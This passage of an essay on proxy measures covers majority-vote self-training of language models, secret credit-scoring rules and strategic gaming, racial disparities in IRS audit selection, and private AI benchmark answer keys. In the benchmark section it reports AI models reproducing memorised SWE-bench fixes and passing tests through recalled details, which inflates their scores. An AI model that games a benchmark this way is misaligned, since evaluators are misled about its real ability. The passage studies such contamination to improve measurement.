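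Preparing the model beforehand worked better. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Majority-vote training then improved its results on separate benchmarks, but had not done so for the standard instruction-tuned version. However, they had kept only worked examples with correct final answers, so this repair also depends on an answer key.

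### Compared with true labels

Majority-vote rewards amplify shared errors more than true labels do once training runs long enough for those errors to build up. In the yes-or-no model, if the initial majorities are correct and a nudge moves the probabilities of yes to 61 and 41 per cent, true labels give changes of +0.238 and −0.242, which move the shared parameter back toward balance. Majority-vote rewards would push it further away. In short runs the harm is smaller and is mostly a matter of less improvement. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues measured 77.2 per cent with majority-vote rewards and 84.5 per cent with true labels.

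The failure is also harder to see because the majority-vote reward, unlike one based on true labels, doesn't measure the model's accuracy on the training problems. The reward approaches 1 and the attempts converge on the same answer whether the model is settling on correct answers or collapsing.

A developer without an answer key can't use true labels for the whole training set, but training on the majority vote can still produce large early gains over the untrained model. To keep those gains, the developer has to stop training before they are lost, which requires regularly testing the model on at least a small set of held-out problems with known answers.

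## Hiding a credit-scoring rule from applicants

The proxies in the earlier cases failed without anyone trying to game them. Loan applicants, however, have a reason to game a credit score and can change some of what the lender measures. Hiding the scoring rule protects it from such manipulation, but can also prevent the lender from learning which scored features cause people to repay.

### The case for secrecy

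Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In the standard model, which follows a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues, the lender publishes a rule, and applicants then change their features if the benefit exceeds the cost. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of holding several credit cards, which has nothing to do with the chance of repaying.

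Suppose a single score measures creditworthiness, and people who start at 0 or above will repay. Raising one's score by a point costs 1, and a loan is worth 2. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0, people who start as low as −2 will raise their scores and get loans. If it requires a score of 2 instead, only those who start at 0 or above will find that score worth reaching. With this rule published, the lender makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants who start between 0 and 2 have to spend money or effort raising their scores, even though they would have repaid anyway.

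If nobody knew the rule, the lender could approve everyone at 0 or above, and no applicant would bear that cost. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) describes the fear of gaming as the standard reason for hiding a model. Tax authorities keep their audit criteria secret for a similar reason.

### Savings and accounts

Suppose a lender records two features, savings and number of bank accounts. Half of the people with no savings repay, and each £1,000 of savings adds 10 percentage points to the repayment rate, because it gets the borrower through a bad month. Having more accounts doesn't affect repayment, but thrifty people tend to open them. In the lender's records, applicants with £2,000 saved always have two accounts, those with £3,000 have three, and so on.

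The table shows the repayment rate that three rules predict for people with £2,000 saved. Savings are in thousands of pounds.

| Rule | With two accounts | After opening two more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 10 × savings | 70% | 70% |
| 50 + 5 × savings + 5 × accounts | 70% | 80% |
| 50 + 10 × accounts | 70% | 90% |
| Actual repayment | 70% | 70% |

All three rules fit the records perfectly. If the lender chooses the last one and publishes it, applicants open two more accounts each. The lender then expects 90 per cent of them to repay, but only 70 per cent do. This is a causal failure, and the lender can detect it from the 20-point shortfall. If the lender had published the first rule instead, an applicant might have saved another £1,000 and become as good a risk as the new score indicated.

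If the lender keeps the accounts rule secret, nobody opens accounts because of it, and its predictions stay correct. Testing the rule on held-out records doesn't help, just as such testing didn't reveal that a driving policy relied on the brake light.

Publishing the rule exposes the error only if the lender compares applicants who faced different rules. Suppose the lender refits the accounts rule to the new applicants alone, all of whom have opened two extra accounts. The rule 30 + 10 × accounts fits them perfectly. Next year's applicants gain just as much from opening accounts, so they also open two extra. The predictions are right again, so the lender sees no error, and applicants keep opening useless accounts. But if the lender pools the old and new records, only a rule that gives accounts no weight fits both groups.

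### Learning from applicants' reactions

*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. In its model, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Applicants see the lender's current weights and spend a limited budget on changing whichever feature raises their score most per unit spent. The lender periodically refits its weights to all the records so far. For each feature that enough applicants have changed, the estimated weight approaches the feature's true effect. The lender may learn nothing from the records about the effect of a feature that nobody has changed.

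A lender that only refits its rule can therefore miss the feature that most improves the outcome. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with two features, the second of which improves the outcome twice as much as the first. The initial rule favours the first feature, so applicants change only that one. If the lender then picks the smallest weights that fit its records, it gives the second feature no weight, so applicants never change it.

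The proposed remedy puts a large weight on untested features whenever the records leave the choice open. This eventually tests every feature, and with enough applicants in each period, the bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the total number of applicants. But a lender might well hesitate to publish a large weight that it has no evidence for.

The result also depends on applicants making real changes. If they borrow £2,000 from a cousin for the week of the application, their recorded savings rise but their chance of repaying doesn't. The lender could then conclude that savings are as irrelevant as accounts.

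Bechavod and colleagues also assume that nothing outside the records affects both the features and the outcome. But thrifty people may open more accounts and also budget carefully, which helps them repay. Ordinary regression then attributes some of the benefit of budgeting to the number of accounts, however many records the lender has.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, remove this bias by treating changes in the published rule as a natural experiment. With one feature, the method has three steps:

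1. Measure how much the average number of accounts changes when the published weight on accounts changes.
2. Measure how much average repayment changes.
3. Divide the second change by the first.

If a higher weight on the number of accounts leads applicants to open two more each and repayment stays at 70 per cent, the estimated effect is 0/2 = 0. If a higher weight on savings leads them to save another £500 each and repayment rises by 5 percentage points, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points per £1,000. For several features at once, Harris and colleagues use two-stage least squares, the matrix version of this calculation.

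The method is valid only if the rule influences the features, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the applicants' backgrounds. A perfectly secret rule fails the first condition, so a lender that changes it learns nothing about causes. The third condition fails if the lender changes its rule because a recession has changed who applies, or if a published rule itself attracts different people. Harris and colleagues suggest varying the weights at random around a reasonable rule. Small variations are fairer to applicants but make learning slower. Under their error bound, a lender that halves the variance of the weights needs four times as many applicants for the same accuracy.

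Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated university admissions based on data from 1,000 real students. They set the effect of SAT scores (a US admissions test) on college grades to zero and gave advantaged students higher scores and better grades. With ordinary regression, 100 extra SAT points falsely appeared to raise a student's college grade average by about 0.05. Over 5,000 rounds, the estimates from the published rules converged on the true effects. However, the simulated students behaved exactly as the theory assumes. They knew the whole rule and responded rationally, given a penalty that rose with the square of their effort. The researchers say that anyone applying the method should first check these assumptions.

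Shavit and colleagues allow applicants to change things the decision-maker can't see. In their algorithm, the decision-maker publishes one rule that ignores every feature, then one rule for each feature, and compares the average outcomes. The decision-maker can also test all these rules at once on separate groups. This shows which rule improves outcomes most, but not necessarily which features cause them. In their example, people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. An insurer that rewards car ownership would therefore see fewer accidents, even though ownership itself doesn't prevent any.

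Shavit and colleagues concede that this testing substantially reduces accuracy while it lasts, and that it suits decisions whose outcomes arrive quickly. That makes it more practical for short-term credit than for mortgages. In all three models, the decision-maker also learns everyone's outcome, but a real lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to.

### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also raise a lender's error rate directly. Ghalme and colleagues consider a lender that designs its rule for applicants who know it, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from the decisions other people received. The "price of opacity" is the lender's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

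In the earlier example, the lender demands a score of 2 because it expects creditworthy applicants to raise their scores. Suppose the starting scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and applicants guess that the pass mark is 1.9. They raise their scores to 1.9 and stop, so the lender rejects everyone who started between 0 and 2. These are 48 per cent of all applicants, and all of them would have repaid. Yet the guessed and actual rules give different results for only 0.6 per cent of the starting scores. If applicants guess 2.1 instead, only those who started between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up, which is 4 per cent of all applicants.

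Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy raises the lender's error rate whenever it changes the decision for a share of applicants more than twice the error rate under publication. Suppose the published rule misjudges 5 per cent of applicants, and secrecy changes the decision for 12 per cent. At most 5 of those 12 points can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In this model, every changed decision turns an approval into a rejection, so secrecy can also lower the error rate if most of the people who lose their loans were bad risks.

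They then ran simulations based on 20,222 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Prosper. The simulated applicants could adjust six features, such as available credit and the length of their credit history. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few other decisions, and still about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Secrecy was therefore hardest on applicants with few contacts. But the simulation used Prosper's own risk score to decide who was a good risk, regardless of who repaid. It therefore measures the damage from wrong guesses but can't show whether any of the six features causes repayment.

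The extra errors come from using a secret rule with a pass mark meant for a public one. If the lender knew that nobody would react, it could lower the mark to 0 and make no errors. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a lender can learn a good secret rule if it knows how applicants will respond, but they consider such knowledge unrealistic.

Lenders also revise their rules over time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the theoretical limit on the lender's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ determines how past rules are weighted. When γ is 0.9, the limit can be ten times higher.

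### If the secret holds

A lender could reply that it doesn't need to know what causes repayment because it only selects among applicants. As Garrabrant pointed out, causal failure disappears when one selects without intervening. As long as the accounts rule stays secret, it correctly predicts that 70 per cent of people with two accounts will repay.

This reply is largely right. Shavit and colleagues show that, if people's reactions to a rule are unrelated to their starting features, the rule's average squared error has two parts besides noise. One is its error on people who haven't reacted, and the other is its error in predicting how reactions affect the outcome. The accounts rule has none of the first, and secrecy removes the second. A proxy that isn't a cause can even make a secret rule more accurate, for example if accounts reflect careful budgeting that the lender can't observe.

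Some applicants may still lose out when the rule is hidden, because two people with equal savings can have different numbers of accounts. Harris and colleagues regard it as unfair to score people differently when they have the same causal features and are equally able to improve them. They prove that if a rule puts weight on non-causal features, there is no limit to how far apart it can score such people. Part of that difference comes from the features people start with, and hiding the rule doesn't remove that part.

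The hidden error starts to cost the lender money once people act on the proxy. Hardt and colleagues warned in 2016 that information about a rule may leak and that outsiders can often infer the rule from decisions. In Germany, volunteers have donated their data to a project that tries to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the agency SCHUFA.

The effects of a partial leak are harder to recognise than those of publication. If 5 per cent of applicants learn the accounts rule and open two more accounts each, average repayment falls only 1 point below the prediction. A lender that believes its rule is secret could easily blame the shortfall on the economy. If it had published the rule, it would at least know when applicants learned of it and which features they had reason to change.

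The lender can also cause the failure without a leak. Suppose it tells rejected applicants that they have too few accounts and should reapply when they have more. They follow the advice, and the lender approves them on scores that overstate their chance of repaying by 20 points.

Secrecy hides the causal failure and reduces the damage it does while the rule stays secret. A leak after ten years does the same damage per informed applicant, 20 points, as publication would have done in the first year. The total could be larger if the lender has since expanded its lending or takes longer to find the cause. It could also be zero if the rule never leaks and nobody gives advice based on it. The lender can restore an outside check without publishing anything, for instance by opening free accounts for a random sample of customers and seeing whether they repay more often than the rest.

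### Publishing part of the rule

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers options between full secrecy and full publication. It shows that a decision-maker can become more accurate by releasing true but incomplete information about its rule. The aim is to reveal enough for qualified applicants to pass, but not enough for unqualified ones to.

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) have the decision-maker publish several possible rules and promise to use one of them. They give the example of an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one of these would have to learn the other to be sure of passing, and many will find that too much work. The model assumes that people change their features only if doing so guarantees approval under every published rule.

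In a simulation by Hikri and Rosenfeld, accuracy was 88.4 per cent with a single published rule, 94.5 per cent with two possible rules and 99.2 per cent with three. They had generated the data so that three straight-line rules could separate the two groups. The results show that such gains are possible, but a lender should not assume it would see them. Hikri and Rosenfeld also used employment records from Alabama, again with simulated reactions, and found that accuracy rose as they allowed more ambiguity but levelled off before the method had used all the ambiguity available. They conclude that an intermediate amount works best.

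In their model, every change is gaming that doesn't alter the person's true classification, so the model doesn't address whether a feature causes the outcome. Ambiguity improves accuracy largely by discouraging unqualified people from changing their features. A lender that wants to know whether accounts matter also loses a chance to test this each time someone is discouraged from making a change.

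Publishing the weights but giving only a range for the pass mark may be a reasonable compromise. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this has the same effect as making changes more expensive. Fewer applicants would open extra accounts, but the lender could still see whether those who did were more likely to repay.

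## Secret selection of tax returns for audit

A tax authority learns what a return left out only if it audits that return, whereas a lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repay. The tax authority therefore sees little of what its selection rule misses. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than 1 per cent of returns and keeps most of its selection rules secret. In 2023, researchers with access to its records estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at three to five times the rate of others, although it doesn't know anyone's race.

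### What the IRS keeps secret

The IRS chooses returns for audit in several ways. One is the discriminant function (DIF), which the IRS manual (2006) describes as a mathematical technique that scores each return for its audit potential. The IRS develops the DIF formulas from research audits, in which examiners check a random sample of returns almost line by line.

The IRS relies on a different program, the Dependent Database, for returns that claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. The program flags returns using fixed rules and risk scores, which draw on records such as birth certificates and custody decisions. It selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014, with no human review at that stage. The IRS conducts nearly all EITC audits by mail. It asks for proof, for example that a child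 lived with the claimant, and generally disallows the claim if the claimant doesn't reply in time.

IRS counsel (2019) advised that no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns, including DIF scores. The IRS keeps these secret because taxpayers could otherwise manipulate their risk of an audit. For instance, someone who knew which gaps in the custody records raised the risk score could falsely claim a child whose records had no such gaps.

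But the secrecy is only partial. The government has disclosed that it uses birth and custody records and that it ignores race and place of residence. Since at least 2015, public documents have also described the aim of the Dependent Database, which is to find people who don't qualify for the refundable credits they claim. (A refundable credit is one that the government pays out even if the person owes no tax.)

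### Estimating race from names and addresses

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on unusually good access to IRS information. The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, and had anonymised data on about 148 million returns for 2014, the results of some 780,000 ordinary audits, and nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS also told members of the team how it selected returns, but its policy limited what they could publish.

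The researchers estimated race from public data on how common each first name, surname and neighbourhood is among Black people and among others. Suppose 12 per cent of the population is Black, and a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood four times. The odds that this person is Black are then 0.12/0.88 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.3, or a probability of about 77 per cent. The calculation assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false, but other methods gave similar results.

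Elzayn and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate a lower and an upper estimate of the gap. They got the lower estimate by dividing each return between the two groups, so the return in the example counted as 77 per cent Black and 23 per cent non-Black. This method understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same names and neighbourhoods. They got the upper estimate by fitting a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black and comparing its values at 0 and 100 per cent. This method overstates the gap if people with a higher estimated probability face more audits than others of their own race, perhaps because they are poorer. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the team matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race.

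On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of others, a ratio of 2.9. The upper estimate gave a ratio of 4.7. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often, but this explains only part of the gap. Among EITC claimants alone, the lower estimate was still 3.00 per cent for Black taxpayers and 1.04 per cent for others.

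### Counting errors or recovering tax

A tax agency can find errors in most of its audits and still recover little tax. Suppose one return has a 90 per cent chance of a $500 error and another has a 40 per cent chance of a $10,000 error. An agency that wants every audit to find something picks the first, although the average error is $450 for the first and $4,000 for the second. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that the algorithmic part of IRS selection has historically been a classifier, which predicts whether someone has misreported.

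In the January 2023 version of their study, Elzayn and colleagues listed minimising "no-change" audits, which find nothing wrong, among the policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers. But in the later manuscript, they trained models to predict whether an audit would find at least $100, and compared them with models that predicted dollar amounts. Predicting whether an audit would reach $100 raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to that of others when the target was all unpaid tax, but lowered it when the target was overclaimed credits. They concluded that this approach didn't explain the gap in audit rates they had observed.

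The choice between those two targets mattered much more. Elzayn and colleagues treated the research audits of EITC claimants as a small population in which they knew the correct tax for every return. They ranked these returns in four ways and selected the top 1.45 per cent each time, to match the real audit rate. Two rankings used predictions from information available before an audit, and two used the actual audit results, which no agency could know in advance.

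| Ranked by | Audits finding underpayment | Average underpayment | Black claimants audited | Others audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 89.1% | $5,952 | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 90.2% | $10,164 | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 100% | $9,595 | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Actual total underpayment | 100% | $22,578 | 0.74% | 1.63% |

About nine in ten audits find an underpayment under either of the two practical rankings, so the success rate hardly distinguishes them. But ranking by total underpayment finds 71 per cent more money per audit and reverses the racial gap.

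The rankings diverge because there is no limit on how much income someone can hide, as there is on the value of a credit. The largest underpayments among EITC claimants came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black. Large credit overclaims usually involved a child the claimant wasn't entitled to claim. These errors were more common among Black claimants, possibly because fewer of them are married and people can't claim an unmarried partner's child.

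The IRS could reply that credit overclaims are what it wants to find, rather than a failed proxy for unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues call the choice of target a policy decision, but they point out that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

Cost is a better defence. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Switching targets would raise the share of such returns from 3 to 93 per cent, and the average cost of an audit from roughly $33 to $345. For the extra $312, the average audit would find about $4,200 more, which is excellent value if the budget can grow. If it can't, each $345 audit would use money that could pay for ten at $33, which on the table's averages would find about $60,000 in total.

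That figure probably exceeds what the cheap audits achieve. The amounts in the table come from thorough research audits, which find errors that a letter about one child would miss. The cheapest audits are those in which the taxpayer doesn't reply and the IRS disallows the credit, even though some of these taxpayers were entitled to it. Still, Elzayn and colleagues accept that in the short term the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns and spend more on each.

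### The agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that initial internal findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. In a letter to members of Congress that September, Werfel (2023) promised substantially fewer audits by mail of refundable credits. The IRS had also changed how its risk score treated information about where children live, and was testing two alternative ways of selecting EITC returns. He also promised to publish the test results.

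Outside reviewers found the follow-up incomplete. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the audit office that serves Congress, concluded that the IRS should consider more measures of performance when it reviews its automated selection. A year later, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector for the IRS, confirmed that the IRS had cut its audits of the credit and was testing two new models. But the IRS had no results yet and had set no goals for judging success.

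Staff cuts have since made the more expensive kind of audit harder to carry out. The IRS lost just over a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents, according to Sahadi's *What are your chances of being audited* (2026). Audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 26 per cent in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026). The pressure to police credits has also grown. Cohn's *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (2026) reports that 26.5 per cent of refundable credit payments were improper in 2025, up from 21.9 per cent in 2024.

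*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers in September 2026. None of these recent figures is broken down by race, so they can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed.

### Was secrecy the obstacle?

Outsiders faced three obstacles to an earlier discovery. The formula was secret, they had no access to individual tax records, and the records contained no data on race. We can estimate how much each obstacle mattered by imagining that the IRS had removed only that one.

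If the IRS had published only the formula, outsiders could have seen which characteristics raised the risk score. They might have applied parts of the formula to household surveys that record race and suspected a racial gap in audit rates, but they could not have measured the gap without knowing whom the IRS audited. The main cause of the gap, the focus on refundable credits, was already public.

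Researchers could have measured the gap much earlier if the IRS had instead kept the formula secret but given them the returns and audit records. Calculating the 2.9 to 4.7 ratio uses names, addresses and a list of audited returns, but not the formula. Even county-level estimates showed signs of the gap. A 2019 study by Kim Bloomquist, which Elzayn and colleagues cite, found that the ten most heavily audited counties were mostly Black and the ten least audited were mostly non-Black.

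If the returns had recorded race but stayed confidential, only the government could have compared audit rates by race, and the comparison would have been simple. Without that data, the IRS could still have found the gap, but with more work and less certainty. It had everyone's name and address, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a method in 2014 for estimating race from such information.

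The IRS always had the formula and the audit results, so secrecy can't explain why its own staff took so long to find the gap. Official access also didn't guarantee that a reviewer would look for it. In *The Earned Income Tax Credit Examination Compliance Strategy Can Be Improved* (2021), TIGTA examined whether EITC claimants in certain states were audited disproportionately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns*, TIGTA suggested that the system was more likely to flag claimants in those states as non-compliant, but didn't explain why.

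Limited access to the records therefore seems to explain most of the delay among outsiders, and the missing race data some of it. The formula's secrecy probably added little to the delay in finding the overall gap.

Secrecy matters more for the part of the gap that the choice of target doesn't explain. Among EITC claimants, the lower estimate of the gap was 1.96 percentage points. Ranking by actual credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 points, so about 45 per cent of the estimated gap must have other causes. Prediction errors are a likely cause. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS's measure of whether a claimed child was ineligible produced more false positives for Black taxpayers. Birth records lacked information about the father for 53.6 per cent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers, compared with 36.9 per cent for other taxpayers.

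When the researchers removed six characteristics from their own model of credit overclaims, the racial gap shrank substantially and the model still found a similar amount of money. They left further work on the real system to the IRS and couldn't say publicly which characteristics drive it, so other researchers can't check whether a similar change would work in that system.

Keeping the formula secret instead of publishing it did not change the failure caused by the choice of target. Secrecy hid the prediction errors, at least from outsiders, and still makes them harder to correct.

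### A Dutch court and a US hospital

The Dutch government gave much the same reason for secrecy in a court case about SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined records from public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour if they knew them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

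The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that nobody could verify how the model worked or whether the intrusion into people's lives was proportionate. It also saw a risk of discrimination, since the government had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court found that the law lacked safeguards to make up for the public's inability to inspect the model, though it did not rule out all secrecy. Unlike the IRS study, the case produced no estimate of how often the system was wrong.

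Access made such an estimate possible in US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

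The researchers used a large hospital's records, which contained the algorithm's scores and the patients' recorded race, costs and health measures. They also knew that the algorithm predicted cost. That alone could have led them to suspect the problem, but they needed the health records to measure it. Those records gave them an outside check on the proxy, as the random research audits did in the tax study.

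### Confidential access for outside auditors

An agency can keep its formula from the public and still show it to independent auditors. Elzayn and colleagues worked under a similar arrangement. They measured the racial gap, tested other targets and identified one that could help the IRS find more unpaid tax, without publishing instructions for avoiding audits. Confidential reviewers can also find errors unrelated to race. In an earlier report, TIGTA found that returns with large losses were more productive to audit than those chosen by DIF, which the small-business division still used for most of its selections.

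Such access protects the public only if the auditors are independent. The IRS decided what to share with Elzayn and colleagues, some of whom worked for the government, and the Treasury reviewed their results for confidential information. Nothing suggests that the Treasury suppressed a finding. But an agency that expects embarrassing results could refuse access, and other researchers can't fully repeat an analysis whose inputs are secret. Giving auditors a permanent right of access and letting them choose their own questions would be safer than relying on the agency to invite them.

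The auditors also need data on returns that the formula would not have selected. With only the ordinary audits, Elzayn and colleagues could have calculated the racial gap, but they couldn't have tested how much unpaid tax audits would find under another target. The research audits made that test possible, although they were only about 2 per cent of all audits for 2014.

For tax audits, confidential access on these terms seems better than full secrecy or full publication. It keeps the protection against manipulation, and it would have removed the main obstacle here, lack of access to the records. Publishing the formula would have let more people look for mistakes, but they could have confirmed few of them without the records. The auditors should be free to publish the target, the error rates and the differences between groups, while the exact characteristics and thresholds stay secret. They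 would still need someone with the power to make the agency act. Two years after the January 2023 study, the IRS had not defined what would count as success in reducing the gap.

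## Private answer keys in AI benchmarks

Makers of AI benchmarks also use secrecy to protect a measure from the people whose work it evaluates. A benchmark is a set of problems for comparing models, and if the answers are public, a model may score well on problems it couldn't otherwise solve. But some of the answers may be wrong, and keeping them secret limits who can correct them.

### Why keep a test private?

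Language models are trained on a lot of internet text, so a published benchmark can easily end up in their training data. Memorised answers raise the score without raising ability. This is a causal failure, or an adversarial one if a developer trains on the answers deliberately. Developers can also tune to a public test by training many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best, so the winning score is partly luck. Keeping the answers private makes both memorisation and tuning harder, but a developer who can submit models to a private test often enough can still tune to the scores.

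Some AI models have memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects. A model sees the description and the old code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests that the model doesn't see. But the projects are public, including their original fixes. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. OpenAI did not estimate how much memorisation raised the models' scores.

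### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a private mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. A program can check the answers, which are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, and a model has less than a 1 per cent chance of guessing one correctly. At launch, no model solved more than 2 per cent of the problems.

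OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and owns the first 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see all of these problems and all but 50 of the solutions, and Epoch could not share them with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about this. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

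The withheld solutions make it possible to test whether access helped. Epoch later added 50 harder problems, called Tier 4, and kept 48 private. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of those, and Epoch withheld the other 20. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems between them, including five of the withheld ones. They therefore solved 25 per cent of the withheld problems and 11 per cent of the others. This gives no sign that access helped, but eight problems are too few to settle the question.

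### How the errors came to light

Experts reviewed every problem before the launch. Besiroglu and colleagues also arranged second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch offered bounties for reporting more errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) gave the original estimate of the error rate as 7 per cent and reported that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of problems.

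In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* attributes one to the grading program and the other to the problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 got both problems right after the corrections. Two problems are worth about 4 percentage points on a 48-problem test, and GPT-5 Pro had scored only 13 per cent in each of its runs.

That May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and Epoch released the new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, on 12 June. Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42 per cent of the set.

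Chance probably doesn't explain the low estimate in 2024. If 42 per cent of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain about eight faulty ones. Problems added later may have been worse, and the June figure may include lesser faults. But it also seems likely that reviewers who read through an author's solution to a very hard problem often miss mistakes, and that finding them requires solving the problem from scratch.

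### What the corrections changed

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. All scores rose, and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87 per cent on the original tiers and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

We should expect rankings to stay stable if most of the wrong answers in the key lower every model's score by the same proportion. Suppose no model can match the key on a third of the problems. A model able to solve 87 per cent of problems then scores 58, and one able to solve 60 per cent scores 40. The order is right, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 27 points to 18.

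The errors did more damage to conclusions about what models could not do. By October 2025, models had solved 57 per cent of the private problems in the original tiers at least once. Epoch AI guessed that running the same models again and again would not raise this above 70 per cent. It allowed a deliberately cautious 10 per cent for errors and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent of problems were probably beyond the models. If the allowance is raised to a third, no problems are left in that group. Some may still have been beyond the models, because the 70 per cent could include faulty problems, which a model can score on by making the author's mistake or guessing what the author meant, but errors in the answer key could explain most of the apparent ceiling.

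### What kind of failure is a wrong answer key?

A wrong answer in the key is a measurement error, and the failure it causes is closest to regressional. If the errors favour some models, choosing the top scorer also selects for those errors. The failure isn't causal, because learning to solve a problem still raises a model's score wherever the key is correct.

The same errors can also contribute to an extremal failure. When the best model solved 2 per cent of FrontierMath, errors in the answer key made little difference to any model's score. Once models can solve nearly all the problems with correct keys, the score barely rises with ability, and most of the remaining points are for matching wrong answers.

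Memorising an answer key helps a model's score especially when the key contains errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that can solve every problem scores 80, while a weaker one that can solve 90 per cent of them scores 72. If the weaker model has also memorised half of the wrong answers, it scores 82 and ranks higher. With a correct key, the stronger model would score 100, so memorising could not put the weaker one ahead.

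OpenAI found signs of this in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter had probably appeared in a later version of the software.

Keeping an answer key private makes its errors harder to find, but also harder to exploit. The tasks with faulty tests even helped detect memorisation, because a model that passes an unfair test has probably seen the solution. A model that gave the same wrong twelve-digit answer as the FrontierMath key would deserve similar suspicion, unless the mistake was an easy one to make.

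### Errors in public tests

SWE-bench Verified was itself a corrected version of an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the older benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common fault was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for unrequested features.

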